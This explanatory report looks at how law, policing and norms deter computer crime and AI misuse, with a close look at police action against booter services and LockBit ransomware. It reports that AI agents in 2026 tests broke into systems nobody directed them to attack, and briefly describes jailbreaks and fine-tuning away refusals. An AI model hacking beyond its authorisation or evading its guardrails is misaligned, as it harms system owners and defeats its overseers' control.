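# Deterring the misuse of AI through law, policing and professional norms, compared with conventional software

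## What deterrence is and how it can be measured

People use malicious software to break into computers, steal data, extort money or knock services offline. The knowledge needed to make it has been easy to find for decades, but most people who have that knowledge never use it to harm anyone. A common explanation is that governments outlaw the conduct, police arrest some offenders, and programmers disapprove of it. The same explanation now comes up in debates about artificial intelligence. If law and custom keep hacking in check, perhaps they can also restrain people who use AI models to write malicious code, run frauds or make sexual images of real people without their consent.

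Testing that idea requires distinguishing between a law's passage, its enforcement and its effect on offending, which people often confuse. A legislature can pass a law that nobody enforces. Police can make many arrests under a law without changing what anyone else does. Offending can also fall for reasons unrelated to the law or the arrests.

### Punishment, denial and norms

Under deterrence by punishment, people refrain from an act because they expect the police to catch them and a court to penalise them. Deterrence by denial makes the act harder, more expensive or less likely to succeed, so people decide against it. For example, a thief may give up when a bank asks for a code from the customer's phone as well as a password, even without considering the risk of prison.

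Social norms are a separate mechanism that works through what people believe is right and what they expect others to think of them. A programmer who reports a flaw in a hospital's network instead of selling it to a criminal may be following a professional norm. Norms can also strengthen the law's deterrent effect. In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin points out that censure from friends and family and the loss of social standing may be far worse for an offender than the sentence, and that an arrest alone can cause both. An offender who works under a pseudonym, among people who admire skilled hacking, presumably has less reason to fear these consequences.

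Incapacitation prevents crime by leaving the offender unable to commit it, even if he still wants to. He may be in prison, or have lost the server or account he needed. If attacks fall after police jail ten prolific hackers, the whole fall may consist of attacks that those ten would have made, with nobody else deterred. Prison also doesn't reliably deter the people who go through it. Nagin and his co-authors concluded that, compared with sentences served outside prison, it leaves later offending unchanged or slightly raises it.

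### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated the decision to offend like any other choice. A person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker wrote that expected utility as

EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where Y is the gain from the offence, in money and in satisfaction, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, and U is the person's utility function, which turns amounts of money into how much the person values them. For someone who cares only about the average result, and who has nothing better to do with the time, the condition shrinks to Y > p × f. The offender acts when the gain exceeds the probability of punishment times its cost.

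Suppose a fraud brings in 100 and the penalty, including lost wages and lost freedom, is equivalent to a loss of 20,000 for the offender. The offender breaks even when the chance of punishment is 0.5%, because the expected penalty is then also 100. At 0.3% the expected penalty is 60 and the fraud is worthwhile, but at 1% it is 200 and the fraud is not.

The other mechanisms can be added to the same calculation. If better defences make half of all attempts fail, the average gain drops to 50, and the fraud is no longer worthwhile even at a 0.3% chance of punishment. If instead the offender would feel shame equivalent to a loss of 50, the total cost rises to 110, more than the original gain. Becker allowed for this with a catch-all variable that included a person's willingness to commit an illegal act.

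In the short form of the condition, certainty of punishment (the probability that an offender is caught and penalised) and severity are interchangeable. Raising the probability from 0.3% to 1% has the same effect as keeping it at 0.3% and raising the penalty to about 66,700. Becker knew that people with experience of the courts believed offenders respond more to the probability than to the severity of the penalty. He showed that, in his model, this could be true only if offenders like risk, so that a small chance of a severe penalty bothers them less than a larger chance of a moderate one.

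### Why certainty matters more than severity

Later research has mostly supported the courtroom view. Nagin singles out five studies of the threat of prison as convincing, and their results vary.

In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short jail term was a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened 25 years or more for a third serious felony, had a moderate effect, with arrest rates about 20% lower among people with two strikes than among similar people with one. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two other studies looked at the age at which young offenders move from juvenile to adult courts and face much harsher penalties. In Florida, offending barely changed at 18. In a national survey, young men estimated their risk of jail for car theft as 5.2 percentage points higher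 once they reached that age, but the study found no convincing change in the offending they reported.

Studies of police presence more consistently find a deterrent effect. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply. In a randomised experiment on crime "hot spots", doubling the patrols cut calls to the police about crime by 6% to 13%. Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension is what deters crime, a narrower claim than the old maxim about certain punishment. There is no evidence on whether compulsory prison after an arrest adds to the effect. Tyler (2024), reviewing the same field, ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

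Two explanations are plausible. Adding years to an already long sentence seems to add little to the threat, and the informal consequences of being caught begin at arrest, whatever the sentence. Deterrence still requires some penalty. The people in the fines trial paid to avoid jail, and a certain but painless consequence would have had little effect on them.

How far this applies to computer crime is less clear. Nagin thinks police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose visible presence leads someone to drop a plan, and he finds only limited evidence that arrests made afterwards deter crime. Nobody patrols the internet in this way. When the police disappeared in wartime Denmark, fraud rose much less than robbery, which may mean that crimes committed out of sight never depended much on visible policing, though this is only one episode. The finding that certainty deters more than severity does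 not show that the present level of certainty deters hackers.

### How often computer crime leads to a charge

Very few recorded computer misuse offences in England and Wales lead to a charge or a summons to court. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* gives 55,576 recorded offences for the year to March 2025. The national bureau that screens these reports passed 2,202 of them to police forces for investigation. Police closed 61 cases with a charge or summons, about 0.11% of the offences recorded. The year before, there were 147 charges or summonses against 40,832 offences, or about 0.36%. Both ratios are rough, because the Home Office cannot link these outcomes to individual offences and some of the charges relate to earlier years.

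For comparison, the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) reports that 6.3% of offences with a direct victim, such as theft, robbery and violence, led to a charge or summons in the year to March 2025, and 7.3% in the year after. The bulletin leaves out computer misuse while the police change their reporting system, so the latest figures for computer misuse are still those for the year to March 2025.

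Most computer misuse cases fail early, because police do not identify a suspect. This was the outcome in 3,190 of the 4,667 cases that police closed in the year to March 2025. At a 0.11% chance of punishment, the hypothetical penalty of 20,000 amounts to an expected penalty of 22.

American figures are patchier. *Readers Guide to Understanding the US Cyber Enforcement Architecture and Budget*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, estimates that about 3 in 1,000 malicious cyber incidents lead to an arrest. That estimate dates from around 2018 and counts arrests, whereas the British figure counts charges. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* reports that US federal courts sentenced 2,590 people between 2014 and 2021 for offences involving hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web. The FBI logged more than a million cybercrime complaints in 2025 alone.

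The rate per offence differs from the rate per offender, however. If every offence carried an independent 0.11% risk of a charge, someone who committed 500 of them would have about a 42% chance of being charged at least once. Prolific offenders may therefore face a real prospect of arrest, while occasional offenders face almost none. The published figures do not show how the risk differs between the two groups.

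### The ordinary law

The conduct is plainly illegal in most places. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The UK's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 likewise starts from unauthorised access. It adds heavier penalties for breaking in to commit a further crime or impairing a computer's operation, which covers much malware and denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic that stop a target from working).

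The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, requires its parties to outlaw a similar list of acts and to help with one another's investigations. Both the Convention and the British act also cover people who make or supply tools for these crimes.

The Convention has more than 80 parties, but TechTarget notes that Russia and China are not among them, and the United States has no extradition treaty with either country. A newer United Nations treaty had three ratifications by mid-2026 and needs 40 to take effect. For an offender who stays in Moscow and attacks only foreigners, the probability in Becker's formula can be close to zero regardless of the statute.

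Under these laws, a person who breaks into a company's systems with a program written by an AI model commits the same offence as one who wrote the program by hand. The law is harder to apply when an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack, as several AI companies' agents did during tests in 2026. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the US Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to a charge under the act as it now stands. Johnson says the obstacle is that prosecutors would have to prove intent, and nobody at the companies had directed the hacks. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, disagreed in part, arguing that after the first few incidents a company can hardly say it did not know what its agents might do.

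### Hosted and open-weight models

AI changes how much control a supplier keeps over a tool after people start using it. A model's behaviour comes from its parameters, or weights, which are numbers it acquires in training. A hosted model, such as those available through ChatGPT, runs on its provider's computers and users reach it over the internet, so the provider can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models, publishes the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run a copy outside the developer's control.

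Most developers add guardrails, meaning training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Users can get around them in two main ways. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer a request it should refuse, for example by placing the request in a story. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a released model's behaviour, often cheaply and with little data, and it can stop the model from refusing at all.

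Hosted models offer the most scope for denial. The provider can run filters that users cannot alter, and when it learns of a jailbreak it can try to block it for everyone at once. Its logs and payment records may also help police identify an offender, which strengthens deterrence by punishment, at least against people who did not sign up with false details. Closing an account is a mild form of incapacitation, since the user can open another or move to a different provider. Norms apply to the company's staff, who decide what the model will refuse and how hard to look for abuse.

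With an open-weight model, most of the denial has to happen before release. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data or decide not to publish the weights. After release, a user can fine-tune the refusals away and choose not to run any separate filter. No provider holds a log of what a private copy produced, and no one can recall the copies. The law can still punish someone who commits a crime with the model, but investigators have to find that person through the victim's computers, the money or the websites where the results appear. Norms can still influence the developer's decision to release, the websites that host altered copies and the communities that share them.

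### Measuring an effect

It is hard to find out whether any of this reduces offending, partly because offences are hard to count. The Office for National Statistics surveys people in England and Wales about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. It estimated 692,000 incidents of computer misuse for the year to March 2025, about twelve for every recorded offence, even though the survey leaves out crimes against businesses. Recorded offences rose by 36% that year, while the survey estimate fell by 32%.

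Other countries also undercount cybercrime. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (2026) found that official reporting by victims was still low, partly because of shame and embarrassment. According to the National Academies, national crime statistics in the United States have limited coverage of cybercrime. A new law can even increase recorded crime if it encourages victims to report.

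Arrest counts are no substitute, because they vary with police effort. In England and Wales, the number of computer misuse reports sent to police forces fell by 35% in the year to March 2025, which the Home Office links to a change in how the national bureau selects cases. Charges fell by 59% in the same year, but this probably does not mean that hackers had become more law-abiding. Nagin raises a deeper objection, which is that figures such as arrests per reported crime leave out the cases in which deterrence worked, because someone considered an offence and dropped it as too risky.

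Enforcement can also cause displacement, where offending moves to another place, tool or method instead of stopping. Reviews of hot-spot policing found no material displacement to nearby streets, and some found that crime fell there as well. Online, changing location can be as easy as opening another website. In *Booting the Booters*, a study of police action against sites that sell denial-of-service attacks, Collier, Thomas and colleagues warn that people may look for new vendors when a market closes. A researcher who counts offences only on the closed site would record a fall even if the offending had moved elsewhere.

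The British survey measures changes in computer misuse but not their causes. The Office for National Statistics estimates that there were 817,000 incidents in the year to June 2026, 23% more than a year earlier but 54% fewer than in 2017. Charges are so rare in the Home Office figures that they are unlikely to have caused so large a fall. Better security may have contributed, and so may a move by offenders into fraud, which has grown since 2017.

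No such series shows what would have happened without the law. A national statute applies to everyone on the same day, so there is no unaffected group to compare against. Comparing places with harsh and lenient laws does not solve the problem, because high crime can lead to harsher laws. Some researchers therefore look for sudden changes in enforcement unrelated to the crime rate, such as extra patrols during terrorism alerts. Others, like Collier and colleagues, model the usual seasonal pattern and check whether offending departs from it after a police operation.

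Synthetic control is another way to estimate the missing comparison. It builds a stand-in for the affected series by combining similar series that the event did not affect. Suppose country A bans a type of website that had been getting 100 visits a day there. Countries B and C have no ban, and such sites had been getting 80 and 130 visits a day there. A mix of 60% B and 40% C also comes to 100, and suppose this mix had tracked A closely for several years before the ban. After the ban, visits rise to 90 in B and 140 in C, which brings the mix to 110. If visits in A fall to 70, the estimated effect of the ban is a drop of 40 visits a day. A plain before-and-after comparison would give a drop of only 30, because it ignores the growth seen in the other countries.

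The estimate depends on how well the stand-in matches what A would have done without the ban. If another event affects A in the same month, such as a payment company cutting off the websites, the estimate includes that event's effect too. Displacement also distorts the estimate. If the ban sends 10 of A's daily visits to C, the mix rises to 114 and the estimated drop grows to 44, so the ban looks more effective even though those visits only moved. Researchers usually run the same procedure on places that had no ban. If they find gaps of 40 there too, the result for A may be due to chance.

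## Police action against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks

Denial-of-service attacks are among the few computer crimes that researchers can count without relying on victims' reports. Many of these attacks bounce traffic off badly configured servers. Since 2014, researchers at Cambridge have run decoys that imitate such servers and log attempts to misuse them. The logs cover enough years for researchers to see how attacks changed after arrests, seizures and warnings, which makes this the best-measured case of police action against conventional attack software.

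### How booters work

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks. The customer opens an account, pays and names a target. Operators often call their sites "stressers" and present them as a way to test one's own server, but customers mostly use them illegally, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025). Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and about $20 buys a month of unlimited use. A typical attack lasts five to ten minutes. It is usually too weak to shut down a major site but can knock a home connection or an unprotected server offline.

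The most common method is reflection. The booter sends small requests to misconfigured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender's, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. These requests use UDP, a basic internet protocol that does not check where a message came from. Collier and colleagues examined the logs of three prominent booters and found that more than 70% of the attacks were probably reflection attacks. Booters can also flood a target directly, sometimes through a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

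Many customers are young people who want to force an opponent out of an online game, and some are teenagers disrupting an online exam at school. They seem to take few precautions against being traced. After the FBI seized dozens of booters in 2022, only about 2% of visits to the seized addresses came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's location, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' summary of the work, describes the typical customer as young, inexperienced and barely aware of how to avoid detection.

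Many people who buy denial-of-service attacks wrongly believe that doing so is legal, or that nobody enforces the law. Website operators were equally unconcerned about the law when researchers interviewed them in 2014. Most of these websites earn little, although the journalist Brian Krebs reported that one, vDOS, made more than $600,000 in two years.

### The effect of the Budapest Convention

The broadest attempt to measure the effect of law on these attacks uses data from before most of this market existed. *Cybercrime deterrence and international legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) uses records of attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. It compares countries that enforced the Budapest Convention with those that did not, and estimates that enforcement reduced attacks by at least 11.8%.

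According to Hui's university in Hong Kong, 23 of the countries had signed the treaty, 12 of them with reservations that let them opt out of particular duties (HKUST, 2017). In countries that enforced it in full, the estimated fall was as large as 68.7%. The researchers estimated that there could be 96 fewer victims per country per day. Countries that opted out of duties to cooperate internationally, such as preserving stored data for foreign investigators, had no comparable fall.

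The difference between full and partial members is the most persuasive part of the study. If attackers avoid victims whose police can get help abroad, they are responding to the chance of being traced, as research on the certainty of punishment would predict. Some hackers evidently thought about the law. Hui and colleagues quote a 2008 forum post advising, "Never hack without knowing the laws".

But the countries chose whether and when to join, and those that accepted every duty may have been improving their policing and network security anyway. The study also found that attacks rose in countries outside the treaty, and if attackers had switched targets, this would inflate the estimate. The researchers thought the deterrent effect would be ambiguous at best without global enforcement. Their results are also hard to apply to today's booter customers, since teenagers who think the service is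 legal are unlikely to check which countries preserve data for foreign police.

### Arrests, seizures and a closed forum

Collier and colleagues compared several approaches that police have tried against booters. They modelled the weekly number of reflection attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend, the time of year and the date of Easter, because attacks follow school holidays. They found five periods when the count fell significantly below the model, and looked for an event that might explain each one.

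| Event | Estimated fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

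Looking for causes after finding the drops makes a chance match more likely, particularly in a period with many police announcements. Differences between countries make coincidence a less likely explanation. After police took down Webstresser, then the largest booter, attacks fell in the United States and several European countries, but not significantly in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

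Court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. In April 2017 a British court sentenced the teenager who ran Titanium Stresser, a service reportedly used for 1.7 million attacks, to two years in custody, but no significant drop followed. Attacks fell sharply after the Mirai sentencing, but other events at the time may have disrupted the market, so the sentencing may not have caused the fall. These results fit the wider finding that severe penalties deter less than a high chance of being caught.

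The longest fall in attacks came after the owner of Hack Forums removed its booter section and banned booter adverts. Hack Forums was a large English-language forum where booters advertised and customers compared them. The owner acted after a phone call from an FBI agent, without an arrest. This was largely deterrence by denial, because newcomers had more trouble finding a working service, but it also removed a place where users reassured one another. Police in 13 countries arrested 34 people in an operation against booter users that December, during the 13 weeks of the fall, so closing the section may not account for all of it.

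Payment companies can also make attacks harder to buy. An earlier study of vDOS, cited by Collier and colleagues, found that only 11% of customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin after PayPal closed accounts linked to booters. vDOS probably still made a profit until police arrested its operators.

The December 2018 operation had a more lasting effect on the structure of the market. It closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the trade. Growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. From then on, the booters' own attack counts rose, while the decoys recorded a flatter trend. Collier and colleagues think booters were moving from reflection attacks to botnets, which the decoys cannot detect. If so, the decoy data alone would have made some of this displacement look like a continuing fall in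 attacks. Daniel Kopp and colleagues found a smaller effect from the same operation using traffic data from internet providers, although they did not adjust for seasonal variation.

### Warning adverts

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when someone in Britain searched for terms related to booters. The adverts warned that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Collier and colleagues indexed attacks in each country to 100 in June 2016. On that index, attacks rose during 2017 with a slope of 3.2 in Britain and 5.3 in the United States. During the campaign, the slope increased to 6.8 in the United States and fell to −0.1 in Britain. British attacks stayed flat until August and then rose sharply.

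The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. The American figures are also a rough guide to what might have happened in Britain without it, since booter users in the two countries share a language and many online communities. The decoys record where the victim is but not who ordered the attack, so the comparison assumes that many attackers choose victims in their own country. Data from one booter gives some support for this assumption, as customers in the Netherlands had ordered 48% of the attacks on Dutch targets.

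Collier and colleagues argue that new users enter the market because the community tells them booting is harmless and effectively legal, and that the adverts contradicted this. They distinguish this effect from classical deterrence by punishment, but the difference is partly one of terminology. In Becker's formula, someone who believes an act is legal puts the probability of punishment at zero, so a longer sentence makes no difference to them. Correcting the belief raises the perceived probability without any more arrests, and may also change the person's sense of right and wrong.

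Later campaigns did not reproduce the British result. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns run in 2021 and 2022 in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in attacks in countries with adverts to the change over the same weeks in similar countries without them. If attacks rise by 10% in the countries with adverts and 30% in the others, the gap is the estimated effect of the adverts.

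Five of the seven campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% in Portugal but rose by 30% during the second Dutch campaign. Because these two significant results went in opposite directions, there is little sign of a general effect across the seven campaigns. The method could have missed a moderate effect, however, because even an estimated 27% fall in Denmark was not statistically significant. Moneva and Leukfeldt also dropped comparison countries whose earlier trends did not match, which is reasonable but leaves each estimate based on three or four countries.

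Several factors could explain the difference. The National Crime Agency was also visiting suspected users at home and running workshops during the same period, and the visits may have caused much of the effect. All of the agency's adverts carried a legal threat, whereas some of the later ones carried an appeal to fellow gamers not to spoil everyone's fun. The last wave, which began in all six countries in December 2021, also covered other kinds of hacking, and Google cut the Norwegian campaign short for an alleged breach of its advertising rules.

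Moneva and Leukfeldt also suggest that the original finding may not have been robust. The British adverts drew only 517 clicks in January 2018, which is few for a campaign thought to have affected attacks across a whole country, although people can read a warning without clicking on it. The British result is promising, but later trials have not confirmed it.

### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

The largest test of domain seizures began on 14 December 2022, when the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters. This took about half of all working booters offline. US authorities arrested and charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. A second wave on 5 May 2023 took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in the first wave. Both waves were part of Operation PowerOFF, a long-running international campaign.

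Vu and colleagues had unusual access because some of them helped the police prepare. They tested and ranked the booters before the first wave, and afterwards hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites. The page logged 20.7 million requests. The researchers combined these logs with commercial estimates of web traffic, four sets of attack records, 1,704 posts from Hack Forums and more than 34,000 messages from booters' channels on the messaging app Telegram.

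Many operators returned quickly. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most used almost the same name with a different ending, such as .net instead of .com, and some gave customers extra days to make up for the interruption. All 11 booters in the second wave came back, after a median of 42 hours.

The websites that returned under new domains lost most of their visitors. Before the first wave, the seized domains had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. The replacement domains settled at about 5,000, and Vu and colleagues put the loss of traffic at 80% to 90%. The second wave cut visits to these replacements by a further 70%, but traffic recovered within two weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that the customers who remained by then were fewer and more committed.

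The number of attacks changed in a different way. The table gives approximate weekly totals around the first wave and the estimated fall after adjusting for trend and season. The estimated fall is a percentage calculated from the coefficients in the study's models. Hopscotch and AmpPot are networks of decoy servers, and Netscout is a company that protects clients against attacks.

| Data source | Before | After | Estimated fall |
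|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, reflection attacks | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot, reflection attacks | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own counters, all attacks | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

All four falls were statistically significant, and Vu and colleagues summarise them as a drop of 20% to 40%. The booters' counters show more than a hundred times as many attacks as any other source, so they are more useful for the trend than for the number of attacks. In Netscout's data, attacks that use TCP, a protocol that booters exploit less often, did not fall significantly, which supports the idea that the seizures affected booters in particular.

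The effect lasted six weeks at most. By February 2023 the Hopscotch count had risen above its earlier level. The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the four sources.

Even the six-week fall may be partly due to Christmas. Police choose December because they expect more attacks during the school holidays, but attack records often show a dip then. There was no comparable wave of seizures at Christmas 2021, yet attacks in the Hopscotch data fell by an estimated 37%, almost as much as after the seizures a year later. In the Netscout data they fell by an estimated 18%, slightly more than after the seizures. AmpPot and the booters' counters showed no significant dip in 2021, so they provide most of the evidence that the seizures had a separate effect. Vu and colleagues therefore describe their estimate as an upper bound.

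Attacks recovered while the seized sites stayed quiet because many small new services made up for the lost volume. Two booters that accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks survived both waves and stayed about the same size. A quarter of the internet addresses that reached the warning page had connected to more than one seized site, which suggests that some customers already knew where else to look. Some customers' automated systems kept sending orders to seized sites. One, probably a reseller's, was still sending hundreds of attack orders a day months later.

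### Fake booters and the fear of arrest

Before the first wave, the National Crime Agency set up several booters of its own. They looked like ordinary services, but people who registered received a warning about the law instead of the means to launch an attack. Officers visited a small number of these people. In March 2023 the agency revealed that the sites existed, so that customers would wonder whether any booter they joined belonged to the police.

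The fake sites received only about 7,000 visits over two months. Traffic peaked at 1,234 visits on 30 December 2022, roughly a third of that day's total for all the seized and replacement domains, and interest faded within about a week. The tactic could have reached many more people through publicity, because anyone who reads that the police run fake booters has a reason to distrust any booter.

Some evidence suggests that attitudes changed. Five years earlier, Hack Forums users who discussed the British police had mostly mocked their lack of skill. After the seizures they talked more about the fear of arrest, and the claim that booters are legal became much less common. Messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 a week over two months. Of the 23 operators who did not return after the first wave, two announced that they were giving up, and offered their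 code for sale or looked for freelance programming work. The other 21 left without explanation.

This evidence is weaker than the attack counts. There were few relevant posts, and Hack Forums had banned booter adverts in 2016, so its members may no longer resemble the people who buy attacks. Police officers were also posting warnings on the forum. Above all, the number of attacks recovered while the talk of risk continued. Either the people who became nervous had never ordered many attacks, or others took their place.

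### A resilient market or a suppressed one

Vu and colleagues call the market fairly resilient, and its recovery within six weeks supports them. A 30% fall that lasts six weeks removes about 3.5% of a year's attacks. To keep attacks down through seizures alone, police would need another successful wave every month or two, and the one they tried less than five months after the previous wave had no clear effect.

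The same researchers also argue that repeated disruption keeps the trade smaller than it would otherwise be. Nearly half of the first group of operators left, and the replacement sites never regained their customers. In 2024 the National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 requests to remove booters from its search results, and they have almost disappeared from those results. A curious teenager now has to work harder to find a service and has more reason to distrust it. Vu and colleagues would count it as a success if booting became something only skilled people did, instead of a cheap pastime. Light Blue Touchpaper adds that even a short lull helps during school holidays, when attacks are more frequent.

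The second argument is harder to test, because it depends on how large the market would have become without police action. Many booters serve customers in several countries at once, so it is hard to find a market that police action has not affected. Collier and colleagues suspect that users in France and Russia rely on different booters, but differences in language and policing make those countries imperfect comparisons. The British adverts came closest to a clean comparison, but the later campaigns did not repeat their effect. The evidence shows brief reductions in the number of attacks, the outcome that matters to victims, but no lasting fall. It does not rule out slower growth. Whatever effect the seizures had seems to have come mostly from denial, since attacks rebounded while most customers still faced little risk of arrest.

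### Later rounds of Operation PowerOFF

Police have since focused more on customers. In December 2024 they seized 27 booters, arrested three operators and identified 300 users for further action. The April 2026 round was far larger. According to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, 21 countries took part, and police made four arrests, carried out 25 searches, took down 53 domains and sent more than 75,000 warnings to people identified as users. Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026) reports that police uncovered three million accounts. On those figures, about one account in 40 led to a warning, and arrests remained extremely rare.

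The letters and emails are a change of method from search adverts, which reach anyone who types the right words. A personal warning tells the recipient that police have connected them with a booter. That should raise the perceived certainty of punishment more than a general notice does, even if no prosecution follows. There does not yet seem to be a study of whether the recipients stopped, and the attack records that Vu and colleagues used end in June 2023.

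The most recent seizure shows how long a booter can survive. In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, which Alaska Native News' *FBI Seizes DDoS-for-Hire Domains as Part of Continuing District of Alaska Crackdown* (2026) describes as one of the longest-running services of its kind. Greig's *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (2026) notes that the department had already seized one of the service's domains in 2022, and cites security experts who put its users at more than 550,000, with prices from €25 to €19,999. The department would not say whether it had arrested anyone.

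Politically motivated attackers have also recovered quickly. In July 2025, in a separate operation called Eastwood, police in 12 countries raided the network behind NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group whose volunteers attack public websites in countries that support Ukraine. Alvarez (2025), in *Societal Cost DDoS Attacks*, records that the group's attack tool stopped receiving targets on 15 July and started again on 23 July. CSIS's *What the Recent DDoSIA Campaigns in Denmark Tell Us* describes further campaigns by the group around Denmark's 2026 election and at Easter. The group's volunteers act out of political conviction, so a warning that attacks are illegal probably has less effect on them than on a teenager who did not know this.

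By September 2026 the number of attacks may have been falling. Woollacott (2026), in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*, partly credits law enforcement, but also reports that attacks have become more intense as criminals use very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if casual customers were leaving and skilled attackers were staying. However, better botnets could have made attacks more intense even without police action.

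## Arrests, sanctions and seizures against ransomware groups

Ransomware groups are harder to deter than teenagers who buy denial-of-service attacks. Their members break into an organisation's network, encrypt its files and demand money for the key. Many groups also copy the data first and threaten to publish it on a "leak site", which is called double extortion. A single ransom can exceed a million dollars, and many members live in Russia or other countries that do not hand over suspects.

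### Developers and affiliates

Large groups usually divide the work. Developers write the malware and run the leak site, the negotiation pages and the control panel. Affiliates, independent criminals, break into networks and use the malware in return for most of the ransom. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout* puts the developers' share at 20% for LockBit, which carried out between a quarter and a third of all ransomware attacks in 2023. Some affiliates buy access from brokers instead of breaking in themselves. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) reports that the average price of access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, partly because of automation and AI-assisted tools.

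No court will enforce these arrangements, so they depend on trust. An affiliate relies on the developers to share the money, protect his identity and supply a working decryption key. The developers need to know that a new affiliate is not a police officer. Victims have little reason to pay unless they believe they will get their files back and the group will delete its copy.

All this trust attaches to the group's name, so the name is valuable and police can target it. An affiliate who picks the wrong partner may lose weeks of work and go to prison, whereas a booter customer who loses $20 can try another site the same evening.

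### Operation Cronos

On 19 February 2024 LockBit's websites went offline, and an hour later they came back with a notice from Britain's National Crime Agency, which had infiltrated the group's network with the help of the FBI and police from nine other countries. The agency's *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group* reports that the agency and its partners took the control panel, the leak site, the malware's source code and more than 1,000 decryption keys. They also seized servers in three countries that ran LockBit's tool for copying victims' data, took down 28 servers belonging to affiliates, and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts.

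Police arrested only two people, in Poland and Ukraine. Two others facing trial in the United States were already in custody, and US prosecutors unsealed charges against two Russians.

The operation differed from earlier seizures in how police used LockBit's leak site. They kept its design, including the countdown clocks that LockBit had used to frighten victims, and for a week used it to publish the group's secrets. They listed the affiliates' usernames. Affiliates who logged in to the control panel found a personal message warning that police might be in touch. Police also hinted that LockBit's anonymous administrator, known as LockBitSupp, had been talking to them. Trend Micro found that within an hour people on Telegram were calling him an informer. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) describes the damage to affiliates'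 trust as a key part of the strategy.

In May 2024 the authorities identified LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. Britain, the United States and Australia froze his assets and banned him from travelling. He had once offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him, and the US government offered up to the same sum for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

The seized records also showed how badly LockBit treated its partners and victims. According to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, up to 114 of the 194 affiliates had paid thousands to join and never received a ransom. LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after victims paid, and some of its keys did not work. After an attack on a children's hospital in 2022, LockBit apologised and said it had expelled the affiliate responsible, but the affiliate stayed and built 127 more attacks.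 A criminal considering joining LockBit could now see that most recruits had earned nothing, which lowers the expected gain in Becker's formula even if the risk of arrest stays the same.

### What happened to LockBit

LockBit opened a new leak site within days of the operation and soon listed dozens of victims. Trend Micro examined 95 names posted afterward and found that more than two-thirds came from attacks carried out before the operation. Others had already appeared on rival groups' sites. In one apparently new attack, the ransom demand was only $2,800.

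LockBit's activity also fell steeply by other counts. Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* recorded 154 victims claimed by LockBit between late February and mid-May 2024, down from 268 in the same period of 2023. At least 48 of the 154 were duplicates, and without them the fall is about 60%. The National Crime Agency estimated that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had dropped by 73%, and that only 69 affiliates remained active. LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80%, according to a Chainalysis estimate cited in *Inside LockBit* (2025).

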